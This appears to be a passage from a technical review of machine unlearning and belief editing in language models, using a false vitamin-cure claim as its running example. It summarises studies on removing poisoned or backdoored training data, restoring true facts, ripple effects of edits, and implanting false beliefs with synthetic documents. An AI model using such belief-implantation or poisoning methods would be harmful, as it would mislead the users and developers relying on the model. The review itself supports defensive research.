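| Method | Corrupted pictures answered correctly (%) | Accuracy on clean test pictures (%) |
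|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 |
| Retraining without the found part | 53.61 | 90.46 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 |
| NPO | 64.84 | 87.59 |
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 |

On average, retraining did much worse than gradient ascent, one of the crudest methods, because gradient ascent never trains on the undiscovered errors. The averages hide some failures. For example, gradient ascent did much worse on random errors than on backdoors. REM was the only method that worked reasonably well on every combination, though it still left almost a fifth of the corrupted pictures wrong.

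Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, report another method that works at α = 0.1. It takes one gradient ascent step, resets the weights most closely tied to the found examples, and then trains on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned pictures, corrected accuracy was high at every α they tried. This is a little puzzling because the remaining data includes the undiscovered poison, and Schoepf and colleagues blame training on it for the failure of other methods. An older method did better on poisoned CIFAR-100 pictures but needed much more computation.

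All of this evidence comes from image classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. It shows that correction from a partial list is possible in principle, but not how many of the 1,000 articles the company would need to find.

### When the developer has found every bad example

If all the poisoned examples are known, retraining without them is again the right target, but faster methods may still not match its result. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example (α = 1). In most tests the poison was 1.5% of the training data, and each method could use up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. They tested an image classifier and GPT-2, a 2019 language model that they trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

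No method consistently matched retraining, and how well each one did depended on the attack. Under an attack that lowers overall accuracy, the classifier scored 69.62% with 1,250 poisoned pictures in its training data and 89.24% after retraining without them. Continuing to train on the clean data raised accuracy to 86.69%, while gradient ascent left the model guessing at random. When the attacker wanted the model to misclassify a few chosen pictures, continued training usually failed, even though overall accuracy looked fine. Gradient ascent helped against that attack on the image classifier, but not against a similar attack on GPT-2. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack when all the poisoned data was identified.

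Pawelczyk and colleagues also hid faint random noise in some training pictures and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they checked whether the model still responded to that noise. Most methods passed a standard membership inference test, which is meant to detect whether an example was in the training data, but the noise test found traces of the deleted pictures after every method.

Experiments on much simpler models support two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move the model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned examples move the parameters in a direction almost at right angles to the updates that clean data produce, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the damage. If language models behave the same way, the company can't expect to remove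 the vitamin claim by training on a large amount of good text about other things.

### Forgetting a false answer and recovering the true one

An image classifier has to pick one of its labels, but a language model that stops giving a false answer can say almost anything instead. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model goes back to giving the correct answer. The study used Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and 1,051 facts about 50 people, including the footballer Ronaldinho and the YouTuber PewDiePie. The model initially answered 65.84% of the questions about these facts correctly.

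Rezaei and colleagues then had GPT-4 write 3,000 short passages, each with five false facts about one of the people. In some versions they mixed in unrelated true facts, such as who designed the Sydney Opera House. They trained the model further on these passages with LoRA, a low-compute technique that learns a small adjustment to the weights. Each false fact appeared about 60 times.

Next they applied three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO and a method they call KL. KL pushes the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from the corrupted model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. All three methods used the false passages and some general web text, but not the correct facts. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

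| True facts about other things in each passage | After the false passages | After gradient ascent | After KL | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46 | 49.32 | 62.10 | 63.12 |
| 5 | 50.71 | 42.17 | 45.16 | 64.92 |
| 10 | 49.35 | 32.73 | 41.80 | 62.80 |
| 15 | 50.36 | 34.85 | 47.52 | 63.95 |
| 20 | 45.72 | 35.29 | 41.95 | 63.41 |
| 25 | 44.45 | 38.03 | 44.65 | 63.91 |

Oddly, false facts did more damage when they appeared among true ones, perhaps because those passages were longer and more varied. In the last row, NPO recovered about 91% of the lost accuracy, KL recovered almost nothing, and gradient ascent left the model worse than training on the false passages had.

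Rezaei and colleagues then looked at individual answers in the version with 20 true facts per passage. They took the questions that the original model got right and the corrupted model got wrong, and sorted the answers the model gave after unlearning.

| Method | True answer came back (%) | Different wrong answer (%) | Same wrong answer as before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 21.28 | 66.31 | 12.41 |
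| KL | 39.23 | 49.72 | 11.05 |
| NPO | 73.40 | 20.21 | 6.38 |

Gradient ascent removed the corrupted model's answer in about 88% of cases and NPO in about 94%. But NPO restored the correct answer more than three times as often, a difference that a test of forgetting alone would miss. Gradient ascent also ruined 32% of the answers that the model still got right after training on the false passages, compared with under 4% for NPO. For example, the corrupted model still gave Mvezo as Nelson Mandela's birthplace, but after gradient ascent it answered Johannesburg.

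The patient is no better off if the model stops recommending the vitamin and recommends a herb.

### Why NPO brought the truth back

Gradient ascent and NPO both lower the probability of the words in the false passages, but NPO eases off. Differentiating its loss shows that NPO takes the gradient ascent step for each word and multiplies it by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the word's current probability divided by its probability in the corrupted model, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1, the multiplier is 1, and the methods take the same step. If β is 1 and the word's probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value, the multiplier is about 0.18. At a hundredth it is about 0.02, so NPO has almost stopped, while gradient ascent keeps pushing.

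A made-up example shows why stopping unlearning early could help. Suppose the false passages say that Mandela was born in the United States, and the corrupted model gives that answer a probability of 50%, South Africa 30% and all other countries 20%. If the probability of the United States falls to 5% and the other answers keep their proportions, South Africa rises to 57%. The correct answer becomes the most likely without anyone supplying it, because it was already second. If unlearning continues, it starts to disturb weights that the correct answer also depends on, and the probability may end up spread over many countries.

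The probabilities that Rezaei and colleagues measured are consistent with this. Both NPO and gradient ascent reduced the probability of the false answers to roughly its original level. NPO returned the lost probability to the original answers, whereas gradient ascent shifted it towards other plausible ones. The researchers caution that the reasons for success and failure still need study.

The true sentences in the passages were also a problem. When a passage contains five false facts and 25 true ones, gradient ascent unlearns five true statements for every false one. When Rezaei and colleagues supplied passages with only the false facts, accuracy in the hardest version rose from 38.03% to 48.15% for gradient ascent and from 44.65% to 58.74% for KL. NPO's accuracy hardly changed. It would therefore help a developer who isn't using NPO to extract the false sentences first and unlearn only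 those.

The methods ranked in the same order with another set of false passages, written from different instructions, but the size of the gap between them changed. With these passages, the corrupted model scored 39.79%. Gradient ascent raised this to 53.26%, KL to 56.98% and NPO to 62.05%. The claim that gradient ascent forgets without recovering therefore depends partly on the passages used in the main test.

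### When the truth did not come back

NPO usually restored correct answers about people's citizenship and the languages they spoke, topics on which the original model had been reliable. It mostly failed to do so for causes of death and awards, on which the model had been unreliable even before it was trained on false data.

In a harsher test, Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the model's knowledge of five people without writing a list of false facts. They swapped names in 3,107 passages based on Wikipedia articles, so that the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau, for instance, replaced Beyoncé in the cast of the film *Dreamgirls*. Accuracy on questions about the five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. Unlearning made little difference, leaving accuracy at 32.41% with gradient ascent, 28.39% with KL and 31.17% with NPO.

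Rezaei and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the methods had no single false answer to suppress. Cousteau also took the place of Madonna, Eisenhower and Gaddafi, among others, so the passages attached conflicting details from many lives to his name, and the model's representation of him may have become incoherent. Distortions in real training data may often resemble this more than a list of wrong birthplaces, which makes this test at least as relevant to belief correction as the one NPO passed.

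Even in the easier test there are reasons for caution:

- **The model had known the truth shortly before.** The false passages were a brief, light addition to a finished model, so the correct facts were probably still largely intact underneath. A model that met the vitamin claim throughout its original training may have no correct answer to return to.
- **The developer had every false passage.** With α at 1, the test leaves open what NPO would do if 90% of the passages were still undiscovered.
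- **The researchers used true facts to choose the settings.** They picked the settings for each method by checking the model on about 100 of the correct facts. A developer can do the same for a vitamin, but not for a question to which nobody has a trusted answer.
- **The damage was partly general.** When the passages told lies about only 25 of the people, accuracy on the other 25 fell nearly as much, from 64.97% to 50.32%. The model seems to have picked up a habit of answering such questions wrongly, and undoing one habit may be easier than correcting a thousand separate facts.

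Repeating the experiment with Mistral 7B gave less encouraging results. The false passages lowered accuracy from 51.95% to 35.03%, and NPO raised it only to 42.47%, recovering less than half of the loss. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) applied the same test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B, which are slightly newer but no larger. All of these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and it's hard to guess whether size would help or hurt. A larger model may have more scattered evidence for recovering the truth, but it may also learn a false claim more thoroughly.

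*OFFSIDE* (2025) added a step that a developer would want, teaching the model the correct facts after unlearning. The experiment used false transfer rumours about 80 footballers and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. A judge model scored how well the answers matched the material to be forgotten. With the larger version, the unlearning method KL cut this score from 9.86 to 0.57, but it rose to 4.55 after training on the correct facts. *OFFSIDE* concludes that the methods had only concealed the rumours.

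The scores do not fully support that conclusion for KL. Eight of the 14 questions about each picture concern true details, such as the player's height, which the corrected material teaches again, so the score would have risen somewhat even if every rumour had gone. The score of 0.57 is also well below the 3.67 the model scored before it had seen any of the rumours, which suggests that KL had removed or hidden more than the rumours.

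Without unlearning, the larger model scored 9.26 on questions about the new pictures after training on the corrected facts, but it still scored 8.36 on the old material. It had learned the correction for the new pictures and kept most of its old answers for the old ones. Similarly, a patient who phrased his question like the false articles might still get the false answer, even after the company had trained its model on the truth about the vitamin.

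## What it takes for a model to hold a corrected belief

Suppose the company trains its model until it always answers that the vitamin does not cure the disease. A patient then asks the model to plan his monthly spending on treatment, and the plan includes the vitamin and leaves out his prescribed drug. The model would answer a direct question from the doctor correctly, but the old claim still affects its advice.

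Belief correction has to meet three conditions. The new belief must be true, or as close to the truth as the evidence allows. Its consequences must show up in the model's other answers and actions. And the correction must leave unrelated knowledge intact, so that a model that stops wrongly recommending a vitamin for one disease still recommends vitamin C for scurvy. The standards for record erasure and concept removal don't directly cover any of these conditions. The *RESTOR* experiments tested whether true answers came back, but only for one fact at a time.

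### A false fact and a distorted concept

How far the consequences reach depends on what the model got wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes facts from concepts. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact, and no general rule follows from it. A haiku is a concept because it consists of rules that distinguish haikus from other poems. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) similarly defines a concept as a compact piece of knowledge that limits what counts as a valid example or use in many contexts.

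A model that has learned that Lincoln was born in 1819 has a false fact. This will cause a short list of related errors, such as the wrong age at his inauguration. A model that has learned that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables has a distorted concept. It will write every haiku incorrectly and mark every real one as wrong. There are too many of these errors to list, but correcting the rule should fix them together.

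The vitamin claim is closer to a false fact, though one with serious consequences. The model would have a distorted concept of a cure if it counted any treatment that people felt better after taking. It would then be wrong about many remedies for colds and back pain, which often pass by themselves. Deleting the 1,000 vitamin articles would do little to correct the concept, since the model could reach the same conclusion from any collection of testimonials. A false belief about causes can also lead to other errors. If the model has learned that a lack of the vitamin causes the disease, it may also recommend the vitamin to the patient's healthy children.

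It is harder to test whether a model understands a concept than whether a person does. Mancoridis and colleagues describe an understanding of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f* as the correct function. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a short exam can rule out all the usual mistakes. For example, someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognize one. A language model might pass the same exam with a function that no human would have, and that differs from f* on examples the exam doesn't cover.

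*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met set conditions, and equally often at editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of ready-made examples, compared with the half expected from guessing. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better, but a correct definition is still weak evidence that a correction has worked.

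### Belief revision in philosophy

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that editing a model's knowledge is a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades.

The classic theory of belief revision dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. It treats beliefs as sentences that must not contradict one another. An agent can simply add new information that has no bearing on its old beliefs. If the information contradicts them, the agent must give something up, and should drop the beliefs that explain and inform the least.

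Suppose a model believes that a magazine is always right about medicine and that it recommended a vitamin as a cure, and therefore believes that the vitamin works. The model then learns that the vitamin does not work. It could conclude that the magazine makes mistakes, or that the magazine never made the recommendation. Either change removes the contradiction. Hase and colleagues note that philosophers have proposed many standards for making such choices but have not agreed on one.

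In AGM, an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't. Bayesian theories use degrees of belief, or credences, and revise them with Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the new evidence, and P(H | E) is the credence in H after seeing E. Say the model gives the vitamin claim a credence of 90%, and then a large trial finds no benefit. That result would occur 5% of the time if the vitamin worked and 90% of the time if it didn't. The new credence is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.09), or about 33%. A second, independent trial with the same result would bring it below 3%.

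Hase and colleagues treat Bayesian theory as the gold standard. The usual argument for it is that an agent who follows it can systematically beat others at prediction games, such as betting on future events.

### Why the right revision is often unclear

Even with this standard, it can be hard to say what a corrected model should believe. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing, and several apply directly to the vitamin example.

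The force of any evidence depends on background beliefs, as the raven paradox illustrates. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. How much evidence it provides depends on how many objects remain unseen. The apple proves the claim if it is the last unseen object and every raven so far was black, but it provides almost no evidence if there are billions more objects to see. Two rational agents with different views about the number of unseen objects should therefore learn different amounts from the same apple.

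In the same way, a trial will hardly change the belief of a model that has learned to treat medical trials as rigged. A tester who looked only at the model's conclusion couldn't tell whether it had revised its belief badly or had reasoned correctly from a bad starting point. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing research that had checked a model's background beliefs. The company may have to correct the model's view of trials as well as the claim about the vitamin.

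New information can also be consistent with several possibilities. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to have the same nationality, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Simple denials are often ambiguous in this way. "The vitamin does not cure the disease" leaves open whether it does nothing, eases the symptoms or makes the patient worse, and each possibility calls for different advice. A correction that only denies the old claim does not determine which of these the model will adopt.

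Missing context makes the choice harder. Editing data sets typically consist of pairs, such as the prompt "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A human doctor would want to know who had withdrawn the vitamin claim and why. The source also matters for security, because a chatbot should accept a correction from its developer but resist a user who insists on something false. Hase and colleagues criticize the usual tests for not distinguishing these situations.

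Even when the new fact is clear, its entailments are hard to label. If biologists learn that a new species is a vertebrate, that should change their credence that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much. Experts may disagree, and averaging the estimates of two opposed camps produces a number that neither accepts. Someone testing the vitamin correction would have the same trouble deciding how much a failed cure should lower the model's credence that the vitamin prevents the disease.

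The most basic doubt is whether a model has one set of beliefs to correct. Some researchers see language models as simulators of the many people who wrote the training data. On this view, a model can continue a text as a cardiologist or as a vitamin salesman, and an edit might change what it writes as one but not as the other. Others compare models to databases, which would make developers responsible for consistency and require someone to enter every consequence of a correction by hand. Training on human feedback counts against both views because it rewards truthful and consistent answers, which moves the model towards a single outlook. Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows how strong this effect is. When a correction fails to spread, the cause may therefore be the editing method, the model's general inability to stay consistent, or its tendency to imitate its sources.

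### A test against an ideal reasoner

To get around the labelling problem, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them. Some properties depended on others, so that a person's place of education, for instance, made certain occupations more likely. The researchers then trained a small language model with 83 million weights on these sentences until it had memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

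They then gave the same data to an exact Bayesian model, which counts each sentence as one observation:

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n) / (K + N)

Here s is a subject such as a person, r is a relation such as "educated at", and o is a possible answer. The data contain N sentences about this subject and relation, n of which give the answer o, and K is the number of possible answers. For a property that depends on another, the Bayesian model averages over the possibilities:

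p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school | person)

The sum runs over all schools. Suppose, for example, that 80% of an architecture school's graduates and 5% of a drama school's become architects. If Arthur Green went to the architecture school with probability 90% and the drama school with probability 10%, he is an architect with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 72.5%. If an edit raises the probability that he went to the drama school to 95%, the probability that he is an architect should fall to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9%, even though the edit did not mention his job.

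Hase and colleagues made such edits to the language model using a light form of finetuning that earlier work had found competitive with specialized editing methods. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the Bayesian one.

| Question | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **All edits** | | |
| The edited fact | 96 | 100 |
| A possibly dependent fact about the same subject | 93 | 76 |
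| The same kind of fact about another subject | 92 | 91 |
| **Edits that should change a dependent fact** | | |
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| The dependent fact | 97 | 1 |

The edits worked perfectly on the facts they targeted and did almost no damage to other subjects. But when an edit should have changed a second answer, the model gave the right one only 1% of the time. One edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. It also did not come to accept the sentence saying that the new claim about her education "is true".

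These results come from one editing method and a tiny model that had never properly learned what words like "not" and "or" mean. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. Still, these edits would have scored nearly full marks on a test that covered only the edited fact and unrelated subjects.

### Ripple effects in pretrained models

Editing experiments on models trained on ordinary text showed a milder version of the same failure. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark built around six kinds of question. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

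| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Nicholas's sibling |
| Composition through the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's |
| Composition through another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has a brother Nicholas |
| Aliases | Prince Roger Nelson has the same brother |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
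| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

They counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only follow-up questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, methods that change the weights averaged between 38% and 66%. Edited models nearly always handled aliases correctly, but scores for logical generalization varied greatly. With ROME, a method that changes a small part of the network where a fact seems to be stored, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts attached to them, so more has to change. A widely discussed vitamin may be hard to correct for the same reason.

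In at least 68% of the failed answers that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model gave something like "unknown", a wrong name, or unrelated text instead of its original answer.

Telling the model the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing its weights. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. So the model could often work out the consequences of a fact it had just read, even when an edit to its weights failed to produce them.

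Later work has tried to update the facts that follow from an edit as well. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts, and describes logical generalization as the hardest type of ripple effect. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits related facts together. It uses questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding a person's employer and then the country where that employer is based. On 200 cases with Llama 3 8B, the method scored 9.4% higher (in relative terms) than its strongest rival, and the advantage grew from 6.3% on two-step questions to 15.8% on four-step ones.

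In that test, however, every method received the other changed facts along each chain of reasoning, so the results show how well a model can combine corrections that somebody has already listed, but not that it can find the consequences itself. The score is also lenient, since it requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 edits from RippleEdits on models that fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. These models scored about as well as two conventional models, or better. But each score covers only the edits that succeeded on the direct question, and those edits differed between models, so the comparison is rough.

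### Changing a definition without changing its use

All these tests concern single facts. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConceptEdit, a benchmark for editing concepts, with 452 concepts and 8,767 examples. Each edit replaces a concept's definition with that of another concept. If an edit redefined "publisher", for instance, the test would check whether the model still counted Victoria University Press as a publisher.

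The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat when the new definition came from a related concept. MEMIT extends ROME to make many edits at once.

| Method | Gives the new definition (%) | Gives it when the prompt is reworded (%) | Other definitions unchanged (%) | Examples reclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 100.00 | 89.60 | 84.53 | 0.66 |
| ROME | 92.46 | 70.92 | 92.75 | 32.74 |
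| MEMIT | 91.18 | 78.47 | 89.89 | 30.75 |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.20 | 87.38 | 76.92 | 3.76 |

Finetuning taught the model to recite every new definition but hardly changed its classifications. ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of them. Some examples may fit both the old definition and a closely related new one, so a low figure in the last column isn't always a failure. But the figures were much the same when the new definition came from an unrelated concept (0.44% for finetuning and 34.51% for ROME), where few examples should fit both.

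Prompting worked well for facts in RippleEdits but poorly here. Perhaps a model that is given a bizarre definition of "publisher" repeats it when asked but otherwise uses the word normally, as a person sensibly might. The benchmark replaces correct definitions with wrong ones, so it may underestimate how readily a model would adopt a definition that fits everything else it has learned.

*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) compared concept edits with fact edits, using ROME on Llama-2 7B. For the same number of edits, concept edits succeeded less often and degraded the model's general abilities faster. Researchers have continued to use ConceptEdit as a test set, for example in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026).

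*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* offers another way to test concepts. The model names the concept behind a question, writes something that relies on it, and later judges its own work under a different prompt. If the judgement disagrees with the earlier use, the model isn't applying one stable concept. This would catch a model that recites a corrected definition but ignores it in practice. A test of correction also needs examples with known answers, because a consistency check would miss a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that always gives haikus lines of five, eight and five syllables.

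### How deep an implanted belief goes

A model might also pass all of these tests and then drop its new belief as soon as someone challenges it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts:

- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
- **Robustness:** the belief survives when the model examines it or someone argues against it.
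- **Internal representation:** the model's internal activity treats the claim as it treats things it learned in ordinary training.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The claims fell into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
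| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then compared three ways of implanting the claim. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (hidden instructions) and kept the best. For mechanistic editing, they broke the description into single sentences and applied AlphaEdit, a recent method related to ROME. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about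 $80 per claim.

One false claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the belief generalized, they asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model usually used the false temperature when the claim was implanted through prompting or synthetic documents. Mechanistic editing often implanted only one aspect of a claim.

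The researchers tested whether models would keep a claim when challenged. They warned the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the claim and sometimes tried to win the argument, while prompted models often gave it up. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases.

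Models' acceptance of the egregious claims was brittle. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Since a belief here means a stable tendency, the model only partly believed the law.

Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and label statements true or false. Ordinary probes labelled most claims implanted by prompting or synthetic documents as true, and the original facts as false. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, and tested them on topics they had not seen. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but with synthetic documents they missed all the events after the end of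 the training data and three of the five before it. A probe that identifies a falsehood may be detecting a quirk of the generated documents, such as frequent words of surprise, rather than the model's disbelief.

The experiments also compared varied documents with paraphrases of the description, holding the total at 40,000 documents. The two did about equally well on direct questions, but varied documents did much better on indirect ones. A company correcting the vitamin claim would therefore want its training data to include case notes, shopping advice and pharmacy instructions, as well as many copies of a retraction.

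Training on synthetic documents can change a model's unrelated behavior, which a correction should leave alone. After training on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, one model brought up the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in health policy. Such mentions became much less common when the training data included ordinary web pages and each synthetic document started with a tag that the model was not trained to predict. The final models still mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

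### From implanting falsehoods to correcting them

Slocum and colleagues replaced truths with falsehoods, and the company wants to do the reverse. There is some reason to expect their method to work in that direction too, since it doesn't require the new claim to be false and it worked better on claims to which the original model had assigned a higher probability. On most of their measures, a simple curve based on that prior probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. A true statement usually fits the rest of what a model has learned, which should make it easier to implant than a false claim about methane-absorbing concrete.

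This argument holds for a false fact surrounded by accurate knowledge. It is much weaker for a distorted concept, because plausibility depends on what the model already believes. If a model has learned that a lack of the vitamin causes the disease, the truth about the vitamin may be as implausible to it as an egregious falsehood. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated facts and that larger systems of connected beliefs remain untested. Hase and colleagues cite a 2021 result that implanting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's existing mistakes, and object that nearly all editing research measures the easier task.

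In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to change how a model regarded a certain kind of behaviour. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including adversarial debate. Yet when the researchers trained it further, an association it had learned earlier still governed how it generalized, and the documents seemed to make the effect worse. Documents that added a new association did steer later training as intended, but correcting a belief usually means overriding an old association, which is where the method failed. A company that keeps training its model after a correction would therefore have to repeat the tests.

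Repeating the false claim to reject it may also carry some risk. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each synthetic document saying the document was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A debunking article argues against the claim throughout, so it may well be safer, but a short warning label on the vitamin articles would probably not be enough.

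It is also hard to tell whether a model believes a claim or is only acting as if it does. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measures cannot separate a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing someone who does. Slocum and colleagues partly address this by putting models in situations where acting on the false claim would cause real harm. A model that was only told to pretend dropped the subtle claims and the false past events much more often than a model trained on synthetic documents. A role can end when the context changes, and nobody can test every context, so the distinction could matter to the patient even if the model has stayed in its role so far.

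*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief is much like checking any other belief a model has. The belief-depth tests should therefore also work for corrected beliefs. A direct experiment would take a mistake that a model learned in its original training, correct it with varied documents, and then test whether the model accepts what follows from the correction, how it responds to pressure, and whether its answers on other topics change. Hase and colleagues explain that suitable mistakes are hard to find because, as models improve, their remaining errors are in subjects so difficult that few people know the right answer, let alone what follows from it.

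## How each kind of change can be attacked and tested

Once the company has changed its model, someone may try to undo the change or show that it never worked. A stalker might look for the woman's address, while a vitamin seller might want the chatbot to recommend his product again. A defence that stops one of them may not stop the other.

| Goal | Possible attacker | Access | What the attacker wants | What counts as a breach |
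|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record erasure | A stalker, or a novelist who is suing the company | The chatbot, the weights, or the versions from before and after the deletion | The record itself, or proof that the company used it | The model reveals more about the record than a retrained one would |
| Concept removal | Someone who wants a forbidden skill | The chatbot, or the weights and some related material | The skill | The model does better than one that never trained on the concept |
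| Belief correction | A seller, a stubborn user, or nobody (ordinary later training can do the damage) | Conversations, future training data, or the weights | A model that acts on the false claim again | The model relies on the claim in its answers or advice |

Access to the model makes a large difference to how a change can be attacked or tested. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) distinguishes between people who see only the released model's outputs, auditors who also have the earlier version, and those who can inspect the weights and gradients as well. A regulator might have the earlier version, but an ordinary user would not. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can train it further.

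A thief could also steal the woman's page from the company's files. Newatia and colleagues point out that most erasure methods need the forget set, so a company that saves up deletion requests may keep her page for months. With their own method, the company stores the gradient of the loss on the whole training set and deletes the page at once. Later it subtracts the gradient on the remaining data to get the gradient on the deleted data. The false vitamin articles don't need this protection because they are already public.

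### Showing that a record was used

Membership inference works because a model usually predicts text it has trained on better than similar text it has not. Gulati and Wunder score a record z by dividing the model's loss on it by the loss of the base model, the version that existed before the training in question:

s(z) = ℓ(z; current model) / ℓ(z; base model)

Suppose training lowers the loss on the woman's page from 4.0 to 1.0, which gives a score of 0.25. On a similar page that the company never used, the loss falls only from 4.0 to 3.8, which gives a score of 0.95, so the lower score on her page reveals that it was used in training.

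Researchers usually sum up such a test with the AUC, the probability that a random record from one group scores higher than a random record from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, while a value near 0 or 1 means it separates the groups well. When evaluating unlearning, researchers often treat 0.5 as a sign that the model has forgotten.

Gulati and Wunder checked this reading on models that had certainly lost the records. They finetuned two small language models on 1,000 records and repeated the finetuning without 200 of them. The test should have given an AUC of about 0.5 for the retrained models. The AUC was close enough to that with a collection of scientific papers, but as low as 0.122 with a collection of books, so the test would have counted a perfect deletion as a failure.

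The comparison group seems to have been the problem. The deleted passages came from books that were probably in the base model's training data, and the comparison passages came from books that probably were not. The test could distinguish the two kinds of book even though the repeated finetuning had used neither. When Gulati and Wunder drew comparison passages from the same pool as the deleted ones, the AUC for one model moved from 0.257 to 0.523.

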